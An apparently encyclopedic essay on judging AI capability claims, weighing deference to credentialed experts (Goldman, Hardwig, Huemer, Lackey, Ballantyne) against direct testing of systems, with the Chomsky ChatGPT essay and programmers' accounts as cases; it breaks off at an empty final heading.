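# Expert credentials versus direct assessment in judging what AI systems can do

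## Capability claims and two ways to judge them

A capability claim is a statement about what AI systems can do, how reliably or by what means they do it, or what they will soon or never do. Professors, company executives, journalists and ordinary users all make such claims, and they often contradict one another. Someone deciding whom to believe can rely on the speaker's standing or try the system directly. When the two methods lead to different conclusions, it is not obvious which to trust.

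An essay in the New York Times of 8 March 2023 set off a dispute of this sort, about three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that such programs find statistical patterns where human minds look for explanations, and that this leaves the programs with permanent defects. Fortune (2023) placed Noam Chomsky among the most influential living linguists and philosophers. Ian Roberts is a professor of linguistics, and Jeffrey Watumull directs AI work at a technology company.

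One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers take it to mean that there is no point in talking to John. The authors wrote that a machine learning program may well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to other people. They reasoned by analogy with "John ate an apple". If that sentence loses its last two words, John is still the one eating, but what he ate is unnamed. If a program treated "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" the same way, removing "Bill" would leave John as the talker and the listener unnamed.

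The essay does not report a test of the sentence on ChatGPT, although it includes a long exchange between Watumull and the chatbot about the ethics of making Mars habitable. On the discussion site MetaFilter, 37 minutes after the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023) opened, a user called justkevin posted ChatGPT's reply, which correctly interpreted the sentence to mean that John will not listen to others and that communicating with him is difficult or impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, also tried the sentence, got a correct result, and found it bizarre that the authors had never checked.

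Two correct replies are still weak evidence. The authors had written "may well", which a single good answer does not contradict, and justkevin agreed with them, for different reasons, that such models have nothing like human intelligence. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the essay but granted that another of its examples, about falling apples, was anecdotal. He thought the examples a prominent critic offered in response were just as anecdotal.

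How much a single reply shows about what an AI system can do depends partly on how the system works. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Because it usually picks partly at random, the same prompt (the text a user types in) can produce different replies. Companies first train the model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further using human ratings of its answers or automatic rewards for correct ones. An agent is a language model that has access to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and runs in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next.

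Elicitation is the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts that a tester uses to get a system to show what it can do. Small choices in elicitation affect the result. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023; extended to newer systems in 2025) tested whether models can do the work of a linguist. The researchers put spaces between the letters of invented words because a pilot study had gone better that way, and they told the models not to draw arrows in sentence diagrams because the arrows kept breaking the code. A tester who skipped these steps would have measured less ability in the same models.

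Their results bear directly on the essay. In one task, the models had to diagram 30 new sentences in which a phrase has moved from its original place, as "when" has in "When do you think she will arrive?" Some used a construction called tough-movement (as in "John is easy to please"), a close relative of the stubborn sentence. Three linguistics graduate students graded every diagram, and the majority grade counted. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both used in ChatGPT in that period, got 20% right. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, got 93%. In Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* (2025), David Mortensen, a computational linguist who took no part in the work, said he had not expected such strong results.

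Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull reasoned that programs which cannot explain the rules of English syntax will probably get such sentences wrong. Models of that generation were indeed poor at explaining syntax, if diagrams are a fair test of it, but ChatGPT still gave the right reading. The essay's weakest step was therefore inferring that a model which cannot explain syntax will also misread sentences. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) gives a reason to expect this, since children use language with great sophistication long before they can make explicit judgements about grammar. With the arrival of o1, most of the essay's premise no longer held either.

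By 2026 sceptics were using much odder test sentences. One group asked models to pretend that "glart" is both a noun for alien creatures and a verb meaning "to please", and to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, write in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that they were not sure of the answer themselves. When they tried the puzzle on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer the sceptics had intended, with a sensible caveat about how the invented verb might work. Futrell and Mahowald add that they do not generally endorse judging models by one-off prompts.

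### Five kinds of capability claim

People who argued about the Chomsky essay were often arguing about different claims: whether ChatGPT gives the right reading of a sentence, whether programs of its type ever could, and whether a right reading amounts to understanding. We can sort capability claims into five kinds. Several of the examples below come from *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who links to the Chomsky essay as an example of denying that AI can do things it can already do or is clearly on track to do. Another comes from a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which the linguist Sandiway Fong (2025) quotes in *Generative AI vs. Generative Linguistics* to contrast Hinton's view with Chomsky's.

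| Kind of claim | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The system did X once | Claude, working with a mathematician, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Williams |
| The system does X reliably | Leading systems complete software tasks of a given length half the time | Williams |
| Systems of this type cannot do X | Programs like ChatGPT cannot tell the possible from the impossible | Chomsky and colleagues |
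| The system does X by reasoning or understanding | Language models understand language in just the way people do | Hinton, in Fong |
| Systems will do X by a given date | An AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Williams |

One confirmed success establishes that a system can do a task at all, however many times other people see it fail. Reliability is a rate, so estimating it takes many trials. GPT-4 got 6 of the 30 movement diagrams right. Someone who tried one of those sentences at random would have had a one in five chance of seeing a correct diagram, while someone who tried five would have had about a 70% chance of seeing at least one. Both could have reported honestly, yet the first might well have concluded that GPT-4 cannot diagram syntactic movement and the second that it can.

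In principle, one counterexample refutes a claim that systems of some type cannot do X, but in practice people can dispute whether the counterexample is of that type. For example, o1 writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and Beguš and colleagues suspect that this explains its lead over the other models. A defender of the 2023 essay could reply that such a system is no longer a program like ChatGPT. That reply may be fair, but only if the defender can define the type without first seeing which systems succeed, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

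Claims about reasoning and understanding are even harder to settle from outputs, and researchers disagree about what would settle them. One commenter on Aaronson's blog agreed that ChatGPT's output looks as if it came from something that interprets sentences, but denied that ChatGPT interprets anything. Aaronson replied that, by the same logic, the models only seem to write working code. Further tests with the difficult sentence would not have changed either person's mind.

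The only obstacle to checking a dated forecast is time. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. Nobody could check that figure by using the systems of 2022. The result came in July 2025, and anyone who followed the news could then compare it with the forecast.

### Credentials, deference and direct assessment

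Credentials are degrees, positions, prizes and reputation, through which other people certify that someone is competent in a field. Deference means adopting a belief, or moving towards it, because someone judged more competent holds it. Direct assessment means judging a capability claim by using the system or inspecting its outputs. The distinction is not always clear, since a reader who believed justkevin's post without trying the sentence was also deferring, to a stranger with no credentials. Unlike the essay, the post included the exact prompt, so any doubter with an account could repeat the test within a minute.

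The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote *Experts* (2001) long before chatbots, but its distinction between objective and reputational experts applies well here. An objective expert has far more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, knows a substantial number of truths about it, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are right. Credentials are primarily evidence of reputation. On Goldman's account, established authorities certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the authorities regard as fundamental, so a credential is about as reliable as the certifiers' own grasp of the subject.

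Goldman also notes that a person can thoroughly know a field's evidence, its arguments and the views of its leading researchers, and still be largely wrong about its main questions. He calls such a person an expert only in a weak sense. AI scholars can quickly become experts in only this sense, since they may have read everything about last year's models without having used this year's.

The second distinction is between esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot check, and exoteric statements, whose truth a layperson can. Goldman adds that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a person's standpoint. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130 in Santa Fe, New Mexico. It was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking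 up.

A product launch can let laypeople check claims about an AI system, much as the passing of time lets them check a predicted eclipse. Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, few people outside the field could find out how a large language model would handle a difficult sentence. Afterwards, anyone could type one in. Once a company retires a model, though, outsiders can no longer repeat the old tests, and later readers have to trust whatever transcripts survive. Claims about unreleased models are esoteric, meaning that only people to whom the company gives access can check them.

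Access to a system's output is not always enough to judge it, either. Any English speaker can tell whether ChatGPT has understood "John is too stubborn to talk to" in the usual sense, but Beguš and colleagues needed trained linguists to say whether a diagram was correct, because most people could inspect the diagrams without being able to judge them.

The same essay also made a claim that nobody could test by chatting with ChatGPT. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way, for instance because its grammar depends on counting words. To test the claim, researchers have to train models on real and invented languages and compare how well they learn. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) cites three experiments from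 2024 in which the small model GPT-2 did worse the more impossible the language was, which counts against the essay. But *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports the conflicting finding stated in its title. A layperson is unlikely to be able to judge which side is right.

It was also the claim Chomsky cared about most. In *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, Chomsky and Mirfakhraie (2023) discussed the essay and its critics a month later. Chomsky's main argument there was that systems which do just as well with impossible languages cannot, even in principle, help explain how humans acquire language. The readers who tried the stubborn sentence had found a real mistake in an illustration, but they could not test the central claim.

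### Who might count as the expert

A reader who decides to defer to experts still needs to know which ones. At least five groups could reasonably be considered experts on a capability claim, and they are in a position to know different things.

- Inventors of the method, such as Hinton, know how neural networks learn and what the design allows in principle. What a particular product does with a particular task they have to find out by testing, like anyone else.
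- Builders with inside access know about training, internal tests and unreleased models. They usually also have a stake in the answer. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI when he wrote his reply to Chomsky, and he added a disclosure to the post after a commenter asked for one.
- Evaluators run the same tasks many times under stated conditions, and so they are the best placed to know rates. The research organisation METR, for example, measures how long a software task can be before a system fails half the time. Their figures hold for the tasks and the elicitation they chose, and may not carry over to other work.
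- Specialists in the task can say whether an output is correct, and whether it is difficult or trivial by the standards of their field. The students who graded the diagrams had this kind of knowledge, which requires no knowledge of how a model works.
- Heavy users learn how a system behaves over hundreds of ordinary jobs, including which prompts help and where it tends to go wrong. They see only their own jobs, and seldom keep count.

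One person can belong to several groups, and a reputation earned in one easily carries over into another. Chomsky and Roberts wrote as specialists in the task. Laypeople have good reason to listen to them on why English speakers understand the stubborn sentence as they do, and on how children come to do so, because their training bears on both questions. But that training gave them no special knowledge of what ChatGPT would output on the morning of 8 March 2023. On that point, justkevin was the better authority, having checked the output.

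## The case for deferring to experts

Anyone can check how ChatGPT interprets a sentence without asking an expert, but most of the capability claims people care about are harder to check. A hospital manager may want to know whether a model can safely summarise patients' notes, and a student may want to know whether AI will be doing most programming in ten years. Neither can find out by trying out a model for an afternoon. The philosophers who defend deference to experts mostly had medicine and physics in mind, but their argument applies to these questions with little change.

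### The argument, premise by premise

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with the observation that he believed all sorts of things without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He asked whether that made him irrational, and argued that it did not. Adapted to AI, his argument runs roughly as follows:

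1. An expert has evidence about what some AI system can do, because she has carried out a long and systematic inquiry.
2. A layperson has not carried out that inquiry, and may be unable to carry it out, judge its merits or even understand it.
3. The layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has done the inquiry.
4. Anyone who has good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe a claim thereby has good reason to believe it too.
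5. The layperson's own judgement on the matter is less reliable than the expert's.
6. So the layperson should accept the expert's view.

Hardwig expected other philosophers to balk at premise 4. He conceded that the layperson's reason is odd because it is evidence about the expert and doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. But he argued that without the premise, many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts need the premise too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. Collecting the data alone took perhaps 50 person-years.

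In Hardwig's view, laypeople may raise objections, but only experts can tell whether those objections are good. A layperson may have to accept that her objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. He allows her not to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to their pressure. If experts disagree, he thinks she should either suspend judgement or admit that whatever she believes has no rational basis.

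Hardwig believes a service station attendant who checks his oil and tells him the level is fine, although he would not call the attendant an expert. The inquiry was simple, and the attendant had done it. The MetaFilter user who typed the stubborn sentence into ChatGPT and posted its reply was in much the same position. In this argument, people earn deference by having done the inquiry, and expertise matters only because many inquiries are too difficult for non-experts.

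### Is it better to think for oneself?

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Michael Huemer (2005) argues in detail for premise 5, that laypeople judge less reliably than experts. He compares three policies for a person of ordinary abilities who faces a public controversy. She can adopt the view most experts hold, which he calls credulity. She can suspend judgement. Or she can assess the evidence and arguments herself, giving no weight to who holds which view. Huemer calls this third policy critical thinking, and teachers usually recommend it.

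Huemer imagines two instruments for telling whether an object has some property, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Someone who can use only one should use the more accurate one, even if the other is her own eyes. Suppose the experts agree on an issue and she thinks it through anyway. If she agrees with them, she has gained nothing. If she disagrees, she is probably wrong, and if she cannot decide, she has probably missed out on a true belief. Where the experts disagree, people with more knowledge and time than she has have failed to settle the matter, so she has little reason to trust any answer she reaches.

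He also poses a puzzle for teachers, in which an undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course tells his professor that he has studied a difficult question in ethics and found the answer. Few professors would adopt the answer based on that report. But if the student's critical thinking is too unreliable for the professor to believe the result, it is hard to see why the student should believe it.

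The natural response is to weigh one's own impression together with the experts' opinions. Huemer replies that a layperson's impression deserves very little weight beside those of many experts, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much. Suppose that someone can use both of his instruments, that they err independently, and that the two possible answers were equally likely to begin with. When the instruments disagree, the better one is right about 73% of the time, so she should still accept its answer. When they agree, they are right about 86% of the time. Adding a weaker judge's assessment therefore doesn't change which answer she should accept, but it does help her decide how confident to be, provided she doesn't overrate it.

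For his argument, Huemer assumes that the layperson has no important evidence that most experts lack. He also allows that it may be best to think for oneself when nobody has discussed an issue publicly, or when experts have not seriously tried to examine it, perhaps out of bias. Such exceptions are common with AI. A solicitor who has spent a month drafting contracts with a new model may well have evidence that most computer science professors lack, and perhaps no expert has yet published anything on how that model drafts contracts.

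### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman wanted to show that it need not be, even in the difficult case where two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinion of her own that she trusts. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that could do the same job for experts:

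- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- the agreement of other experts, which adds support only if they are not simply repeating one another;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the appraisals that lie behind credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records, which he thinks may be the novice's best source.

Interests are often the easiest of these to look up, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers have the same reason to be cautious about a company's claims about its own AI model.

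Arguments can help a novice in two ways. She has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification if she has good grounds for believing an argument's premises and can see that they support its conclusion. This is rare, because she can't judge many of the premises for herself. She can have indirect justification even if she can't judge any of the experts' answers to each other. If one expert has an answer to every point the other makes, and the other has none in return, she may infer that the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. In the dispute over the Chomsky essay, readers who tried the "stubborn" sentence themselves had direct grounds for rejecting one of the essay's illustrations. Someone who only followed the argument online and noticed which side kept producing answers would have had weaker, indirect grounds. Goldman warns that quick and polished answers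 may show only that the speaker is a practised debater.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, takes that worry much further, arguing that a novice can use the five sources well only if she already has the expertise she is looking for. A skilled debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly. Scientists constantly have to rely on one another, so only someone who knows the field can distinguish healthy reliance from herding. Long disputes tend to have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of people who set out to manufacture doubt about scientific findings. Levy accepts that people consult credentials, funding and the rest, but thinks they do so only to extend trust they already have. They trust a professor because they already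 trust the university that appointed her or the contrarian website that interviewed her.

Track records look like the most promising exception. Levy, for example, writes that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions, but he can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. He thinks this kind of check has narrow limits, though. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a user can see that a program ChatGPT wrote for her runs without knowing that it exposes her customers' passwords.

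Levy's argument concerns disputes that persist, and he says that easily understood records tend to end disputes. His argument therefore does little to weaken capability claims that a short test can settle. It is a much bigger problem for claims about what AI will become, since a novice can find highly decorated researchers on every side. His advice to trust well does not help the novice much there either, because the people with inside access usually have a stake in the answer.

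### Replacing one's own view, or taking advice

A layperson who has found an expert she has good reason to trust still has to decide whether the expert's view should replace her own or be one more thing to weigh. Joseph Raz argued for replacement in his account of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended that account to belief. Jennifer Lackey sets out their position and rejects it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*.

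On Zagzebski's account, an authority gives people a reason that replaces their other reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it knows she is in a hurry but does not weigh that against the law. Someone may treat another person as an authority on a subject if she conscientiously judges that believing what that person believes will get her closer to the truth than trying to work it out herself.

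Raz argues that a person who makes more mistakes than an authority does better to follow the authority every time than to form her own opinion first and then give the authority's some extra weight. Where the extra weight leads her to side with the authority, she errs only as often as the authority does, but where she still disagrees, she errs as often as she did before. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red, and it flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to choose green always and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which would make them right on only 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

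Lackey objects that replacement leaves people helpless when an authority says something outrageous. If a churchgoer's pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men, and his word has replaced all her other reasons, she has no way to recognise the claim as absurd. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone is no authority after all, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey replies that a patient can notice this only by weighing the prescription against what she already knows. Lackey also denies that the error rates favour replacement, because a person who follows the authority except when she knows the authority is wrong will do better than one who follows every time.

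Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers rather than authorities, and weigh their testimony along with all the other evidence. Juries already do this when they hear experts from both sides. Treating experts this way also changes what makes a good one. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. She hasn't seen the test results or heard the colleague's reasons. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may even know that it is, but she cannot answer any questions about it. Lackey concludes that she should not have asserted it flatly as an expert. Likewise, a famous computer scientist should not announce that a model cannot reason just because a colleague said so.

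Lackey seems to me to be right about AI, at least.

Raz's argument holds only if "there is no other relevant information available", and a test result is relevant information. A reader who had replaced her own view with Chomsky's would have had to go on believing that ChatGPT may well misread the "stubborn" sentence, even after seeing the correct reply. Zagzebski could say that the reply shows Chomsky is not an authority on ChatGPT's output, but the reader can conclude this only by weighing the reply against his word.

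### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) opens with Pauling as an example of a trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. For Ballantyne, expertise in a field requires enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser lacks one or both.

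Experts can easily trespass by accident, because many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One example is how ChatGPT will interpret an English sentence. The answer depends on facts about both ChatGPT and English, but the expertise behind the Chomsky essay was mainly in language. AI researchers run the same risk when they say a model can do a doctor's or a lawyer's job, because they may know the model well but know very little about the job.

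Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which outsiders are badly placed to know. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question, but then it is odd that informed people are still arguing about it. The third and most tempting is that the trespasser's skills carry over, as skills sometimes do. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But Ballantyne thinks skills are often hard to transfer between fields, and that people who fail to transfer them may not notice. Even when a skill does transfer, the expert still has to get the relevant evidence.

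Levy and Varley take a more lenient view in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. A linguist who writes about language models could meet that condition by taking seriously the findings of people who test the models.

### An appeal to credentials in the AI debate

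A 2025 forum post is an example of deference to experts. Its author put the chance of artificial general intelligence within seven years at well below 0.1%, and claimed to be more than 95% confident in that figure. The author defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can think, learn and solve new problems at least as well as people do. Early in the post, the author cited a survey in which about three quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up language models (making them larger and training them on more data) would lead to such a system. The author also linked to a video by an AI researcher, recommending the researcher as someone with better credentials.

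Both appeals are reasonable starting points. How far scaling can go is a technical question, and a layperson has good reason to care what researchers think. But the survey answer concerns only scaling, while the author's figure covers every route to general intelligence. A researcher could doubt that scaling will be enough and still see a fair chance that someone will find another method within seven years. Most of the author's confidence must therefore come from elsewhere, and much of the post is the author's own reading of the evidence.

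The author was also selective about which experts to believe. The post lists failed predictions by prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton's from 2016 about AI and radiologists, as grounds for scepticism about bold forecasts. In the discussion below the post, the author mentioned that Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, had given a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030. The author said it was unclear whether Sutton meant building an intelligent system, and advised readers to treat the figure as a goal rather than a forecast. That may be a sensible reading, but the author was a layperson treating experts' statements as advice to be weighed. Hardwig and Huemer would both have told the author to suspend judgement where experts are this divided, which is very different from giving a probability of 0.1%.

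### What credentials leave out

The main objection to deferring to experts on capability claims is aimed at premise 3, that the layperson has good reason to believe the expert has done the inquiry. A medical qualification is fairly good evidence of that, because doctors study the diseases they treat and human bodies stay much the same. AI companies, however, replace their models within months. A doctorate from 2015 certifies mastery of methods, but neither it nor a Turing Award is evidence that its holder has tried a model released last month.

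In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann favours defining experts as people who have more evidence than most others at the time and are better at reasoning from it. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, but if someone brought him to the present, he would know less about the solar system than a schoolchild. Given time to study, he would become an expert again. Similarly, an eminent AI researcher who has not used the current systems may have the reasoning skills but lack the evidence, though she could catch up quickly.

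Defenders of deference can reply that this kind of evidence is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Specialists know the earlier work in their field, so they can tell whether an impressive result is new or whether much older programs could do the same. They also know about test contamination, where a model's training text included the test questions or close copies of them. For example, we learn little from a model's perfect solution to the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, because the puzzle and its solution are all over the internet. A specialist would change the rules so that the usual solution fails, then check whether the model adapts its answer. The linguists who tested models on invented words took a similar precaution.

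Specialists also know where models typically go wrong. Many of ChatGPT's failures look plausible, although Levy pictured them as obvious nonsense. A model may produce a fake reference that looks exactly like a real one, and a user who never looks it up will count the answer as a success.

This reply is a good defense of specialists who have examined the system in question or who explain how to examine it, but not of those who have done neither. Someone can know all about contamination without knowing how a particular model will respond to a newly altered puzzle. But once a specialist has written the puzzle, a layperson can often give it to the model and check the result herself, while deferring to the specialist on what makes a fair test.

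She can also ask the specialist which model he tried, when, and with what prompts. If he cannot say, he may still be right, but Hardwig's argument no longer gives her a reason to defer to him.

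## The case for judging by what the system does

A layperson who knows which model a specialist tried, and with what prompts, can often repeat the test herself. Once she has seen the result, it is not obvious what the specialist's standing adds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, wrote in 2007 that, in general, argument screens off authority, meaning that someone who has the full argument for a statement learns very little more from the reputation of the person making it.

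### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky imagines a listener called Arthur who hears surprising statements about rocks from two people, neither of whom gives reasons. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears surprising statements about physics from David, who gives detailed arguments and references, and Ernie, whose argument depends on several leaps of faith. Each says his explanation is the best he could give to anyone. Arthur again gives the first statement a 90% chance of being true and the second 10%.

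So far, a strong authority and a strong argument seem to be worth the same. Suppose Arthur now asks Barry and Charles for their arguments, and David and Ernie for their credentials. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases, and their references check out. David and Ernie have roughly the same credentials, whether strong or weak. David should keep his large advantage over Ernie, but Barry should lose nearly all of his advantage over Charles.

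Yudkowsky uses a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night to explain the difference. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%, but if she knows that the sprinkler is on, she should put it at 90%. Knowing that the sprinkler is on screens off the time of day, meaning that learning it is night should not change her 90% estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

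Expert opinion belongs to a similar chain. If a statement is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they meet those arguments. A person who learns only that experts believe the statement can reason backwards, first to the existence of good arguments and then to the truth. A person who already has the arguments can skip the first step, and the experts' belief tells her nothing more. In symbols:

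P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". Once the argument is given, adding the expert's belief does not change the probability of the statement.

This works only for a listener who can follow the argument. Anyone else may be impressed by a technical case but cannot judge it, so Barry's reputation matters to them as much as before. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can do without authority entirely. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener cannot make up for that by studying the evidence the speaker did mention. Some steps in an argument may also rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than the same statement from himself. But a good argument easily outweighs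 that difference. Yudkowsky had found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books and needed only algebra to show it.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conditions seldom hold, because people present a full case to an audience able to understand it in only a few technical areas, and even there the stated arguments are often a small part of what convinced the speaker. If Hanson is right, the equation fails in most real disputes. Suppose an expert's belief rests on ten observations and she mentions two. A listener who has checked those two still learns something from her belief, because it carries information about the other eight.

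### A program that someone has run

A test result takes the place of the argument in this chain, and it is often easier to obtain in full. Suppose that half the programs an AI writes work, that a working program always passes a certain set of tests, and that a faulty one passes 5% of the time. A program that passes then has about a 95% chance of working, or odds of 20 to 1. If a famous engineer recommends the program because she watched it pass those tests, the odds are still 20 to 1, just as they would be if Charles had watched.

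Now suppose the engineer has also read the code, and her readings are right nine times in ten, whatever the tests show. Her approval then raises the odds to 180 to 1, a probability of over 99%. She might notice the exposed passwords that an ordinary user would miss. Her opinion counts here because she has evidence that the tests did not supply, as Hanson's objection predicts.

Once a reader has run and tested a program herself, she doesn't need the reporter's reputation to judge whether it passes. That reputation still matters for judging how the program was produced. The reporter may have shown the best of forty attempts or repaired the code by hand, or a nearly identical program may have been online for years. The finished program may look the same in each case, so the reader has to rely on the reporter's honesty and, to judge whether the program is new, on his knowledge of the field. A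 computer-checked proof leaves much the same questions open.

### The practitioners' case

Working programmers have made a less formal version of this argument. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (June 2025), the software developer Thomas Ptacek described friends who were convinced that AI was a fad. He thought they were smarter than he was and had been reluctant to contradict them, but he did so because he found their arguments poor and thought people on the two sides were often using different AI tools.

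He wrote that some programmers were asking ChatGPT for code, pasting it into their own projects and finding that it didn't work. The enthusiasts were using agents, which read the existing code, write files, compile the result and run tests. Both groups could be reporting accurately on the same model. A language model may well call a function that doesn't exist. Someone who pastes in its code discovers the mistake herself and concludes that the model makes things up. An agent passes the compiler's error back to the model, which tries again, usually before the user has noticed anything.

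Ptacek read the model's code line by line rather than asking anyone to trust the model. He edited almost all the code he used from Gemini 2.5, the Google model he then preferred. When people complained that language models are random, he answered that the code they produce is not. A competent programmer can find out what that code does. Screening off applies here as it does to a disreputable speaker. Once a programmer has read and tested the code, she has little reason to care that a model wrote it.

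He limited his claim to software. He was inclined to believe the sceptics in art, music and writing about their own fields, and he was not interested in whether language models would ever lead to general intelligence.

One of Ptacek's best examples is an incident that his readers cannot rerun. He gave server logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer the newest, and in seconds it spotted corrupted disk metadata on a machine his team had been complaining about for months. Readers have to take his word for this, so he presents his credentials, including some thirty years of shipping software. Other programmers were unimpressed. Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* is one hostile reply. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted 695 comments on the forum Hacker News within two hours, and quoted a later one in which Ptacek said he aimed less to persuade people than to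 disrupt a stale argument among the uninformed.

Hanson's objection also partly defends the sceptical friends. Experienced engineers may have good reasons to distrust AI-written code even if they cannot turn those reasons into an argument Ptacek would accept. A year later Willison (2026) quoted the engineer Charity Majors, who took it for granted that the tools worked and thought both camps had a point. In her view, teams that committed to AI were making real leaps in what they could do, but the sceptics were right to worry about teams shipping code faster than engineers could read it.

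Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company OthersideAI, wrote *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) for people outside the industry. He said he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English and leave for four hours while the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons, changed whatever did not work well and told him when it was ready. When he tested the result, he said, it was usually perfect. People who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 had been right, he wrote, but the models had since changed beyond recognition. He compared judging AI by the free version of ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He told readers to pay for a subscription, select the strongest model instead of the default, and give it real work, such as a contract or a messy spreadsheet.

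CNN's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, by Eadicicco, reported that some experts doubted that even paid tools could do what Shumer described, especially since he had been vague about the model and the app. Shumer told CNN that he mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of "medium to high complexity" and for testing purposes. James Landay, who co-founded Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, thought the essay overstated AI's role in software development. He added that a machine can test whether code works, while many people's jobs have no such check. CNN also cited METR's finding that developers took 19% longer on their work when they used AI, although the study used tools from early 2025.

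Landay's second point matters most for the rest of Shumer's argument. Shumer predicted that what had happened in his own job would soon happen in law, medicine and accounting. He was also almost certain that anything AI could half do today it would do nearly perfectly in six months. Testing an app cannot confirm either claim. Chilson and Frazier (2026), whose reply is also called *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but rejected nearly everything else in the essay.

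### Shumer's earlier claim

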